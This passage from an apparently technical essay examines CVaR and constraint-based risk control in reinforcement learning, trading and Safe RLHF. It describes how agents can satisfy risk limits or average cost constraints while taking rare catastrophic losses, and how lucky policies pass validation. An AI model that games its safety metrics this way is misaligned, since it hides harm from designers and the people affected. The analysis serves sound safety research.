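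In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), Armstrong and Brigo extended the argument to incomplete markets and to every coherent measure. They define a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ stands for the risk measure, as a position that costs nothing or less, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. Anyone who holds a portfolio Y can add k units of such a position X, because subadditivity and positive homogeneity give

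ρ(Y + kX) ≤ ρ(Y) + k · ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

The trader can make k as large as desired without breaching the limit. For a trader who cares only about gains, the limit is provably useless exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. The same positions are unboundedly bad for a risk manager whose dislike of a loss grows even slightly faster than the loss itself.

Whether a ρ-arbitrage exists depends on the market. If all returns are normally distributed, a limit on the 1% CVaR fails only if some portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.665, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic for periods of a year or less. In a complete market, the limit fails if the risk-neutral probability of some states is at least 100 times the true one, which is the same exchange rate of 100 as before. The standard Black–Scholes model of option prices contains such states whenever the stock's expected return differs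 from the safe rate.

They also tested real option prices, including the gap between buying and selling prices. For each day of one week in February 2014, they looked for a ρ-arbitrage among S&P 500 options that expired that March. They used two probability models, one based on past returns and the other on the option prices themselves. Both models produced a ρ-arbitrage every day, even for averages over the worst 0.4% of outcomes, so a limit on the average over the worst 1% would have failed every day too. Repeated runs of the first model gave noticeably different thresholds, and another model of crash risk could change the answer. The test also assumed that a trader could buy any quantity at the quoted price.

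These limits apply once, to the final payoff. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) notes that the situation is very different when the limit is dynamic.

### Sensitivity to large losses

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise an average and don't have S-shaped preferences, but they can also exploit CVaR if they can enlarge their gambles. Suppose a policy could take B's gamble eight times in each episode, with all eight copies winning or losing together. It would gain 9.6 in most episodes and lose 80 in 1 in 1,000. Its CVaR would be eight times 0.08, or 0.64, which is better than A's 0.6. Enlarging the gamble further would raise the CVaR again.

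Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, studied when this can happen to an investor who weighs average return against measured risk. Their market has one period, no trading costs and no limit on position size. In the worst case, which they call strong ρ-arbitrage, the investor can find a series of portfolios whose average return rises without limit while their measured risk falls without limit. Every positively homogeneous measure except the worst-case measure, and so CVaR too, allows this in some market without true arbitrage (a free chance of gain with no possible loss). The worst-case measure sets the risk equal to the largest possible loss, which is too strict to use.

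The property that rules it out is sensitivity to large losses. A risk measure has it if every position with some chance of a loss becomes unacceptable once it is large enough:

if P(X < 0) > 0, then R(kX) > 0 for every sufficiently large k

For B the risk is −0.08k, which never becomes positive, so CVaR fails. Herdegen and colleagues trace the failure to positive homogeneity, which means that doubling a position only doubles its risk, so enlarging an acceptable position can never make it unacceptable. For convex measures that satisfy a mild continuity condition, Herdegen and Khan prove that sensitivity to large losses is exactly what prevents strong ρ-arbitrage in every market without true arbitrage. They also propose a modified measure, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which has this sensitivity and is no harder to compute than CVaR.

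CVaR does pass the test for positions whose average return is zero or negative, whereas VaR passes only for positions that are certain to lose. A catastrophe can leave VaR unchanged. It does affect CVaR, but gains in other episodes can offset it. Herdegen and colleagues question whether this offsetting is appropriate when a bank's depositors bear the loss and have no share in the gains. The same objection applies to a delivery robot, since a pedestrian it injures gets no benefit from its faster deliveries on other days.

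### How much carries over to a bounded environment

The results about unlimited gains apply only when an agent can take unlimited positions, which most trained agents can't. If every step's reward lies in a fixed range and the episode has a fixed length, the return is bounded, and so is the score. A trading agent with unlimited leverage or a system that can run many copies of one risky action at once comes closer to the theorems' assumptions.

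Bounding an environment's returns limits the gap but does not close it. With an ordinary return of 1.2, a policy can match A's CVaR of 0.6 while risking a loss of 4.8 at odds of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000 the loss can be 58.8, and at 1 in 100,000 it can be 598.8. The environment's lowest possible return limits how large the loss can get. If that return is −10, as in B, the policy has a higher CVaR than A once the loss is rarer than about 1 in 1,870.

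The reward for taking the risk must also be large enough. In a complete market, investors may earn extreme premiums for bearing crash risk. Comparable rewards are not guaranteed in a factory or on a road, but they are easy to imagine. Suppose that skipping an inspection saves 1 per episode and causes a loss of 50 in 1 episode in 10,000. The saving is 200 times the expected loss of 0.005, so skipping the inspection improves both the average and the 1% CVaR, even though a designer who regards the loss as ruinous would object.

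A designer can create S-shaped preferences unintentionally. If the designer cuts off negative rewards at a floor to stabilise training, or ends the episode at the first failure, the agent has a form of limited liability, because it loses nothing more by turning a small accident into a large one. Under a separate limit on the CVaR of actual damage, it would then be the kind of agent that Armstrong and Brigo describe, though it would still need suitable gambles to get around the limit.

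### What trained hedging agents do

The most direct evidence about trained agents comes from deep hedging, in which a neural network learns trades that offset the risk of a contract its owner has sold. The agent might also add a speculative bet that exploits the risk measure. Horikawa and Nakagawa claimed in 2024 that this happens in complete markets that allow such bets.

*Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in an incomplete market. Each agent has sold a 63-day call option, for 3.16, on an index that starts at 100. Each day it chooses how much of the index to hold, and it cannot borrow more than 100. The simulated market has changing volatility, with parameters fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The researchers trained each agent on 400,000 simulated price paths to minimise the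 CVaR of its hedging error, then tested it on 100,000 new ones.

They compared the agent with delta hedging, a standard method that holds the index in proportion to the option's sensitivity to the index price. Subtracting the standard position from the agent's leaves the extra trade that the agent has added. If that trade needs no initial money and has negative measured risk, they call it a statistical arbitrage. This is nearly the same as a ρ-arbitrage. They trained agents at eight CVaR levels, including these five:

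| Share of worst outcomes in the CVaR | Average profit of the extra trade | Measured risk of the extra trade | Rank correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.372 | −1.306 | −0.27 |
| 80% | 1.371 | −0.807 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 1.370 | 0.071 | −0.27 |
| 15% | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.94 |
| 5% | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.97 |

When the CVaR covered half or more of all outcomes, the agents largely abandoned hedging. Their extra trade made a high average profit but had a very fat tail of losses. At 50% the trade narrowly missed the formal definition of statistical arbitrage, but François and colleagues regard it as much the same behaviour. These agents made nearly identical profits, which suggests that they had settled on the same trade, probably borrowing to hold more of the index. When the CVaR covered only the worst 15% or less, the agents hedged. The agent trained on the worst 5% had a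 CVaR of hedging error of 3.10, about 0.12 lower than delta hedging. Its extra trade lost money on average, as insurance usually does.

In a later experiment, *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also let the agent trade an 84-day call option with a strike at the current index level. With CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, the measured risk of the extra trade was between 1.58 and 1.78 in all five reported cases, so the experiment showed no statistical arbitrage.

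These results count against the idea that CVaR training always produces hidden bets. They also show that trained agents find such bets when the average covers too many outcomes. But in neither experiment could the agent make the trade best suited to gaming a narrow CVaR, which is to sell many cheap options that pay out only in a severe crash. Armstrong and Brigo found their ρ-arbitrages in a market with a full range of strikes. Nobody in these studies trained an agent in such a market, so the hedging evidence doesn't contradict the theorems.

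### Why per-step rewards cannot express CVaR

In general, a designer cannot build CVaR into the reward for each step and then use an ordinary learning algorithm. Such an algorithm maximises the average of a sum of rewards, and the CVaR of the whole return does not behave like such an average.

Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which of two tasks the agent faces. After heads, it chooses between a guaranteed 1.3 and a guaranteed 0.6. After tails, it chooses between A and B. The 1% CVaR over all episodes is as follows.

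| Choice after heads | A after tails | B after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Sure 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

After tails, B is better if the agent takes 1.3 after heads, and A is better if it takes 0.6. Under any sum of per-step rewards, the agent's average score is half its average after heads plus half its average after tails. The heads half is the same whether the agent chooses A or B after tails, so what the agent does after heads cannot change which of them is better. So no per-step reward can reproduce this table's ranking, even one that depends on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

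The first row also shows that averaging across tasks can hide a tail loss. B's CVaR on its own is 0.08, but mixing in an equal number of safe, easy episodes halves the frequency of its loss and raises the CVaR above A's. A designer who measures CVaR across a mix of tasks may therefore accept a policy they would reject if they measured it on the dangerous task alone.

CVaR can still serve as a training target if the reward arrives at the end. For a return G, the 1% CVaR is the highest value, over all cutoffs v, of

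v − 100 · E[max(v − G, 0)]

The best cutoff for B is 1.2, which gives 1.2 − 100 × 0.001 × 11.2 = 0.08. An algorithm can hold the cutoff v fixed, give the agent a reward of v − 100 · max(v − G, 0) when the episode ends, and then adjust v as the policy changes.

This makes learning harder, because the agent gets no signal along the way about which of its actions mattered. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that risk measures on the total return generally have this drawback. They cite Neagu and colleagues (2025), who tried several leading algorithms on hedging in this form and got satisfactory results only from direct policy search. This method adjusts the policy's parameters by following the gradient of the final result, and it needs outcomes that are differentiable in the agent's actions, which many environments outside finance don't have.

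Another option is to penalise the CVaR of each step's reward separately. CVaR is subadditive, so the sum of the separate risks is at least as large as the risk of the whole return, which makes this penalty conservative. But it also penalises swings that cancel out over an episode, such as a hedge that loses on one day and gains on the next.

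## Does a limit on cost work better than a weighted penalty?

A limit on cost is easier to choose than a penalty weight λ, because the designer only has to decide how many crashes are acceptable rather than how much return a crash is worth. But the limit usually applies to the average over all episodes, so it still allows rare catastrophes.

The usual formal model of a constrained problem is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The limit d applies to the average total cost C of an episode:

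maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, solves this by training on a penalised score and adjusting the weight along the way:

score = E[G] − λ · (E[C] − d)

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (E[C] − d))

Here η is a small step size. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty on each unit of cost. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. The term λ · d does not depend on the policy, so between updates to λ the agent trains on its reward minus λ times its cost. Constrained training is therefore weighted-penalty training with an automatic rule for setting the weight.

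### A budget of one crash per hundred episodes

Suppose a safe policy earns 6 and never crashes, while a risky policy earns 10 on average and crashes in 20% of episodes. The designer allows at most 1 crash per 100 episodes. The risky policy alone breaks this limit, but the agent can choose randomly between the two policies at the start of each episode. If it chooses the risky policy with probability p, it earns 6 + 4p on average and crashes at a rate of 0.2p. It reaches the limit at p = 0.05, so the best permitted policy uses the risky policy in 1 episode out of 20 and earns 6.2 on average.

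*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) warns about this kind of solution, in which an optimal policy combines infrequent catastrophes with overly cautious behaviour the rest of the time. The limit allows these crashes, and the recorded cost includes every one, so the agent has hidden nothing.

The designer may still dislike the result. The agent gains 0.2 in average return for one crash per 100 episodes, which is worthwhile only if a crash does less than 20 units of harm beyond what the return already includes. A designer who puts that harm at 1,000 would value the mixed policy at 6.2 − 10 = −3.8, below the safe policy's 6. They probably meant 1 in 100 as the worst tolerable rate, but the agent will crash that often if doing so raises its average return.

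An average limit also ignores how the cost is spread out. If the cost signal records the size of each loss, policy B from the earlier sections has an average cost of 0.01, because it loses 10 in 1 episode in 1,000. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows the agent to use B in every episode, and would also allow a policy that loses 1,000 in 1 episode in 100,000. Limiting the CVaR of the cost is stricter, but it still ignores how the cost is spread within the worst 1% of episodes.

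### When a fixed weight gives the same policy

In the crash example, a fixed weight λ gives a score of 6 + (4 − 0.2λ) · p. The agent always plays the risky policy when λ is below 20 and never plays it when λ is above 20. At exactly 20, every mixture has the same score. No fixed weight on the crash rate itself makes the policy that the limit selects the only optimal one.

A penalty that applies only to the part of the cost above the limit can reproduce the constrained solution. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that the weight required depends on the penalty's shape. Certain penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can work at a finite weight, if the problem meets some regularity conditions. Smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically need a weight that grows without bound. The table applies both kinds to the example, with r for the crash rate and ρ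 for the weight.

| Penalty | Weight | Crash rate of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| λ · r | Below 20 | 20% |
| λ · r | Above 20 | 0% |
| ρ · max(0, r − 0.01) | Below 20 | 20% |
| ρ · max(0, r − 0.01) | Above 20 | 1% |
| ρ · max(0, r − 0.01)² | 1,000 | 2% |
| ρ · max(0, r − 0.01)² | 10,000 | 1.1% |

The squared penalty always leaves some excess because it is almost zero when the excess is very small. At a weight of ρ, the best policy exceeds the limit by 10/ρ. In practice, large weights also amplify the noise in the agent's estimates and can make the agent too cautious.

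The Lagrangian method avoids guessing the weight, but it may not converge. Suppose the agent in the example switches completely to whichever policy is better at the current λ. After a risky round, λ rises by 0.19η, and after a safe round it falls by 0.01η. λ therefore stays near 20, with about one risky round for every nineteen safe ones. Averaged over training, the agent plays the permitted mixture, but a designer who stops at any round gets either the safe policy or the risky one.

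Real agents change more gradually, but their costs also swing around the limit because λ reacts late. Belouadah and colleagues measured this on nine simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. After breaking the limit, a standard Lagrangian agent took an average of 5 to 26 rounds of training, depending on the task, to get back under it. At the end of training, its average cost was above 25 on four of the nine tasks, but clearly above on only two.

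Belouadah and colleagues' own method, CSPO, adds a squared penalty on any cost above the limit to the Lagrangian score. It scales the penalty so that the correction is stronger where the cost responds less to changes in the policy. CSPO returned to the limit within 2 to 8 rounds on average and finished below 25 on all nine tasks. They also prove that the added term leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged, because it is zero whenever the policy is within the limit. In the crash example, the solution would therefore still be the policy that crashes once in 100 episodes, even with a better algorithm of this kind.

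### Average limits on language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's preferences between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one reply.

A single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness forces a compromise between them. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, while keeping the average cost below a limit. The Lagrangian method turns this constrained problem into training on the reward minus λ times the learned cost.

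The average covers all prompts and replies, so very harmless replies can make up for a harmful one. Suppose the limit is −10 (learned costs can be negative) and nineteen replies each have a cost of −12. The twentieth can then have a cost of 28, because the average is still −10.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a limit on average cost gives no guarantee about the worst replies. They propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy.

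The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. When each policy's replies are sorted from least to most costly, the new policy counts as safer if its cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any rank. Strict dominance would prevent a policy from offsetting a worse reply at the top with milder replies at lower ranks, which averages and CVaR allow.

RAD relaxes this condition to make training practical. Let Q_ref(q) be the cost that a share q of the reference policy's replies fall at or below, and let Q_new(q) be the same for the new policy. RAD requires

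∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and w(q) sets how much each rank counts. Equal weights treat every rank alike, while putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives a version based on CVaR.

The formula adds up improvements and counts every worsening as zero, so a policy can satisfy it even if its tail is worse than the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy's cost is 20 for 99% of replies and 50 for the other 1%, while the new policy's cost is 0 for 99% and 500 for 1%. With equal weights, the improvement is 19.8, which passes a requirement of 10. With all the weight on the worst 10% of replies, the improvement is 18, which also passes, even though the average cost of the worst 10% rises from 23 to 50.

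Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee an improvement of κ in the chosen risk measure only if the new policy is no worse than the reference policy at the ranks that count. They say any such worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training. But the formula above does not itself push the policy in that direction, because it gives no credit for lowering a cost that stays above the reference policy's.

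### What RAD achieved in experiments

To train with RAD, Chittepu and colleagues sample two replies per prompt, score them with the cost model and calculate the quantiles of the scores. They then compare these with the reference policy's by solving an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into the other with the least movement, counting only moves from a lower cost to a higher one. A small smoothing term makes the result differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how much a change at each quantile would help and adjust the probabilities of replies accordingly. As in the Lagrangian method, λ rises while the requirement is unmet.

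They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to follow instructions, and also used the resulting model as the reference policy. Its average cost was about zero, so they set κ to 10 for RAD and the limit to −10 for safe RLHF to make the two comparable. All methods used the same reward and cost models, trained on BeaverTails, a public set of human preferences.

The table shows the share of replies to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classified as safe. It also shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. For HarmBench, a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each model's replies with those of safe RLHF and picked the less harmful reply in each pair. The figures are averages over three training runs.

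| Training method | Safe replies | HarmBench: won / tied / lost against safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
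| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |

The exponential, power, Wang and linear weights cover all replies but count the more harmful ones more heavily. Five of the seven versions gave a larger share of safe replies than safe RLHF, and two gave a smaller one. The VaR version varied by about 10 points between runs, so its low average is uncertain. On HarmBench, the exponential and power versions had the clearest advantage, while the CVaR version's lead was within the variation between runs.

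The CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst 10% of replies compared with safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and the reward model preferred its replies less often. This is a reasonable trade for a designer who worries about harmful replies, but the experiment barely measures the rarest ones, because a reply that occurs once in 10,000 prompts makes up only a thousandth of the worst 10%. The cost model that guided training also scored safety in the first test, so that test could not reveal harms the model fails to detect.

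RAD also assumes that the reference policy is an acceptable standard. In these experiments, almost half of the reference policy's replies were unsafe, so a model could beat it at every rank and still be unsafe. If the reference policy has a good average that hides disastrous advice in one of every 10,000 replies, a new policy that gives such advice equally often still passes the dominance test.

### Limits that hold in every episode

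Another approach is to limit the cost of each episode instead of the average cost across episodes. The agent's choices then have to depend on how much of the limit is left. If the limit is 25 units, a robot that has used 2 can take a shortcut that it should avoid from the same place after using 24.

Sauté RL, introduced by Sootla and colleagues in 2022, adds a record of the budget to the state that the agent observes. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward for breaking the limit, and increases the penalty's weight during training. One trained policy can work with different budgets because the budget is part of its input.

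Moghimi and Ávila Pires also track the budget, but they combine this with a Lagrangian method. For a budget b, they replace the usual constraint with

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0

The excess max(0, C − b) is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the excess is zero in practically every episode. Episodes under budget can no longer offset episodes over it. The choice of budget matters a great deal, because in the crash example a budget of zero crashes would force the agent to play the safe policy every time, while a budget of one crash per episode would let it play the risky policy every time.

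Several versions were tested on a task in which a simulated car must reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25. Some versions trained on one fixed budget, and others on many budgets drawn at random.

| Limit applies to | Training budgets | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, budget not tracked | One | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
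| Average cost | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | Many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over budget | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess over budget | Many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All three agents with an average limit kept their average cost within it, but they went over 25 in roughly a third of episodes, and the cost in those episodes was about twice the budget. Tracking the budget made little difference on its own, while changing what the limit applied to made a large difference but reduced return somewhat.

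Even so, the stricter limit did not hold in every episode. This may be partly because Moghimi and Ávila Pires build a tolerance into training. With a limit of exactly zero, λ could rise but never fall, because the average excess cannot be negative. They therefore let λ fall whenever the average excess is below a small positive number. This makes training easier, but it turns the rule back into a limit on an average. In the crash example, a budget of zero with a tolerance of 0.01 would again allow 1 crash per 100 episodes.

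A single budget can also let an agent do more of one kind of harm if it does less of another. In a harder version of the car task, the cost combines driving into hazards, touching vases and moving them. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each of these its own budget. With a budget of 15 for each, the agent earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while the agent with one combined budget earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2, so separate limits did not prevent good performance here.

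Tracking a budget works best when harm builds up gradually. The remaining budget changes only after harm has occurred, so it gives no warning of a first crash. The agent has to learn from training which actions lead to a crash.

### Overriding dangerous actions

A runtime override checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that look dangerous, regardless of how rare the danger is or how well other episodes went.

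*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared such an override with a Lagrangian penalty. The agents balanced a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, and a planar quadrotor (a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane). At each decision, the agent chose a control action and how long to hold it. Holding actions for longer saves communication and computing but gives the system more time to become unstable.

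The override used a simplified physics model to predict the tilt at the end of the holding time. If the predicted tilt exceeded a threshold, a standard backup controller took over and acted for the shortest allowed time. The Lagrangian agent received a penalty based on the same prediction, but it could still carry out the action.

On the planar quadrotor, the Lagrangian agent's rate of hard safety violations was 35.40% at its best point in training and 59.35% at the end. With the override, the rate was zero. On the pendulum, the final Lagrangian rate averaged 43.49%, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points between runs, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. The Lagrangian agents were also less efficient, holding their actions for 21% to 52% less time across the three tasks.

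In a further test with a three-dimensional quadrotor, however, a Lagrangian agent trained with a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, had no violations. It held its actions for about 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.30 for the agent with the override, and the override never activated. Haroon and colleagues attribute the Lagrangian agent's success to the new algorithm, which kept the policy away from the danger threshold. The failures on the smaller tasks may therefore be due as much to the original algorithm as to penalties in general.

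Haroon and colleagues' proof does not fully support their claim that the zero rate on the smaller tasks is true by construction. It shows only that the backup controller does not increase a measure of the system's overall distance from balance, provided that the simplified physics holds and the controller stays within its power limits. As they note, the tilt could still grow briefly while this measure falls. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, even this proof fails at the shortest holding time they chose.

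An override therefore needs to detect danger correctly before the action, and it needs a backup that still works at that point. Both are available for a drone hovering near a known balance point, where engineers can write down the equations of motion. Haroon and colleagues exclude navigation, manipulation and systems with unknown dynamics from the method's scope. A language model's reply has no equations of motion, so another learned model would have to check it, and that model would also make errors.

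In the crash example, suppose an override prevents 19 out of 20 crashes and barely reduces the return. The risky policy's crash rate falls from 20% to 1%, and the remaining crashes are those the override fails to detect. The agent can then use this policy in every episode, stay within the designer's limit and earn nearly 10.

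## Can an agent learn to avoid a loss that training rarely shows?

An agent can learn to avoid a rare loss if its training includes either that loss or enough milder losses with the same cause. If training includes neither, no risk measure will help.

Policy B loses 10 in 1 episode in 1,000, so it has a 37% chance of showing no loss in 1,000 episodes and a 90% chance of showing none in 100. With a CVaR penalty and λ at 0.5, its true score is 1.23, below policy A's 1.4, but it scores 1.8 on a sample without a loss.

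A small sample that does contain the loss makes B look worse than it is. In a batch of 100 episodes, the worst 1% is a single episode, so the estimated CVaR is either 1.2 or −10, while the true value is 0.08. Training usually runs over many batches, and the estimates then average about 0.13, which is close to the true value. An agent that follows B for 100,000 episodes suffers about 100 losses. But if the loss occurred once in a million episodes, the same training run would have a 90% chance of containing none.

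### Selecting lucky policies

Developers often train several policies, or save several versions of one, and keep whichever scores best. This favours policies that were lucky in the test. Suppose 20 candidates all behave like B and each runs for 1,000 test episodes. On average, about 7 show no loss and score 1.8. A candidate with one loss scores 1.23, and one with two losses scores 0.66. These differences in score are due to chance, because all 20 candidates carry the same risk.

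| Test episodes per candidate | Flawless candidates out of 20, if the loss occurs once in 1,000 episodes | If it occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.1 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 18.1 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 7.4 |

If A competes against a single B, each with 1,000 episodes, B wins 37% of the time. If A competes against all 20, A wins only if every B shows a loss, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Trying more candidates therefore makes the problem worse unless each one also gets more test episodes.

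Picking the policy with the best score is normal practice. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) ran validation episodes after every ten training steps and kept the best scorer, so a 250-step run produced about 25 candidates. Testing the winner again on new episodes gives a fairer score, but a policy like B still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 new episodes without a loss.

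### Learning from the worst episodes

A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely. The standard version for CVaR uses only the worst episodes in the batch. If N is the batch size and α is the share of outcomes that the CVaR covers, the update follows

(1 / αN) · Σ (G_i − v) · ∇ log π(actions in episode i)

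The sum runs over the worst αN episodes, G_i is the return of episode i, and v is the cutoff, the highest return among those episodes. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make the episode's actions more likely. Because G_i is never above v, each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return fell below the cutoff.

With 400 episodes per batch and a 1% CVaR, the algorithm learns only from the four worst episodes. If the agent follows B, 67% of batches contain no loss. In those batches, the four worst returns all equal the cutoff, so every term in the sum is zero and the agent learns nothing about B's risk. In the other 33%, the loss enters the sum with a factor of −11.2 and pushes the policy away from B. The agent can therefore learn to avoid B, but nearly all of its evidence comes from 1 episode in 1,000.

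### Blindness to success

Discarding the better episodes also causes a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. They demonstrated it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes away 32 points on average. The short path has the best average return, while a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes.

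The standard CVaR agent never learned the long path. At times it took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes went well, so none was among the worst 5%. In most training steps, all of the worst episodes ended without reaching the target or the guard and returned exactly −32, so the update was zero.

The accompanying theorem applies when a policy's worst episodes all have the same return. Let β be the share of episodes with that return, and suppose β is larger than α. The chance that the algorithm sees anything better among its selected episodes within n training steps is then at most

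n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α at 5% and β at 25%, this probability is below 1 in 10 million, even over a million steps. Larger batches reduce it further.

Blindness to success means the agent fails to learn from good episodes, but it doesn't hide losses, because the agent's poor returns are visible in its score. It could still lead indirectly to hidden risk if a designer gave up on CVaR training and went back to maximising the average return, which in this maze favours the guarded path.

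### Seeking out hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, starts by training on the average over all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α over the first 80% of training, so the agent sees good strategies early on. It also uses the cross-entropy method, a technique for sampling rare events, to make dangerous conditions more common in training.

The sampler needs some feature of the environment that the designer can adjust, such as how often a guard appears. After each batch, it shifts the settings towards the conditions in the worst episodes. The algorithm then weights each episode by its probability under the original settings divided by its probability under the new ones, so that the update still applies to the original environment. A fifth of the episodes keep the original settings, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent learns.

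Suppose B's loss happens only on an icy road, and the simulator makes the road icy in 1 episode in 1,000. If the sampler raises this to 1 in 10, the 320 adjusted episodes in a batch of 400 contain about 32 losses instead of 0.3. Each icy episode should then get a weight of 0.01 to correct for the oversampling. In their experiments, Greenberg and colleagues kept all weights between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. Here, the minimum of 0.2 would count each icy episode twenty times too heavily, which errs on the side of caution about ice.

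In theory, sampling directly from the worst 1% of outcomes reduces the variance of the update at least a hundredfold. Real samplers only approximate this, but the experiments still showed clear benefits:

- In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path. Using only the sampler left the agent blind to success, and using only the gradual narrowing led it to the short path, so it needed both.
- In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car whose driver sometimes braked hard. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents of an agent trained on the average. The standard CVaR agent did worse than that agent even on CVaR.
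- In a task of assigning servers to user requests, CeSoR normally kept five servers and added more during peaks. The standard CVaR agent paid for eight all the time.

The dangerous events in the first two tasks were much more common than B's loss. The leading car had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, so this happened in about 4% of episodes, or about 16 in each batch of 400. The sampler also learns what is dangerous from episodes that have already gone badly, so it could not target ice until an icy episode had occurred. If the simulator has no setting for ice, the sampler cannot target it at all.

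### Treating a rare loss as noise

Some algorithms keep only a running estimate of each action's value. In temporal-difference learning, the agent updates that estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is the learning rate. Suppose B is a single action that ends the episode and η is 0.1. One loss lowers B's estimate from 1.2 to 0.08, far below A's 1.1, which is an overreaction. After 23 more episodes of B without a loss, the estimate is above 1.1 again, so the agent prefers B as it did before the loss.

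Researchers at the University of Melbourne studied the overreaction in *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk* (2020). Their task had two states and two actions, and the right action earned 0.5 more on average. They drew the rewards from a distribution with frequent, very large gains and losses. After an initial period of exploration, standard temporal-difference learning ended every remaining episode with the best policy in only 1 of 100 plays. Estimating the immediate reward separately from future value raised this to 16, and an estimator that gives outliers less weight raised it to 80.

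This estimator suits their task, where extreme gains and losses are symmetric noise around a stable average. It would be dangerous for B, whose only outlier is the loss that matters. It weights each reward by

w = (ν + 1) · s² / (ν · s² + (r − m)²)

where m and s² are the current estimates of the mean and variance, and ν describes how heavy the tails are. In a sample of 1,000 episodes of B with one loss, and with ν at the paper's value of 1.1, the first round of this calculation counts the loss about one nine-hundredth as much as an ordinary episode. The estimated mean becomes 1.2 to four decimal places. A designer who adopts this remedy to stabilise training can therefore erase a loss that the sample did contain.

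### Extrapolating from milder losses

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates very rare losses from more common ones. Let X be the loss, meaning the return with its sign reversed. The method first chooses a threshold u that a modest share of losses exceed, such as the worst 10%. It then subtracts u from each of those losses to get the excesses, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Under this distribution, the probability that an excess is at most y is

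1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the probability of larger excesses falls. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes 1 − exp(−y/σ), and at ξ = 1 or above the average excess is infinite. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies the choice because, for a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches this form as the threshold rises.

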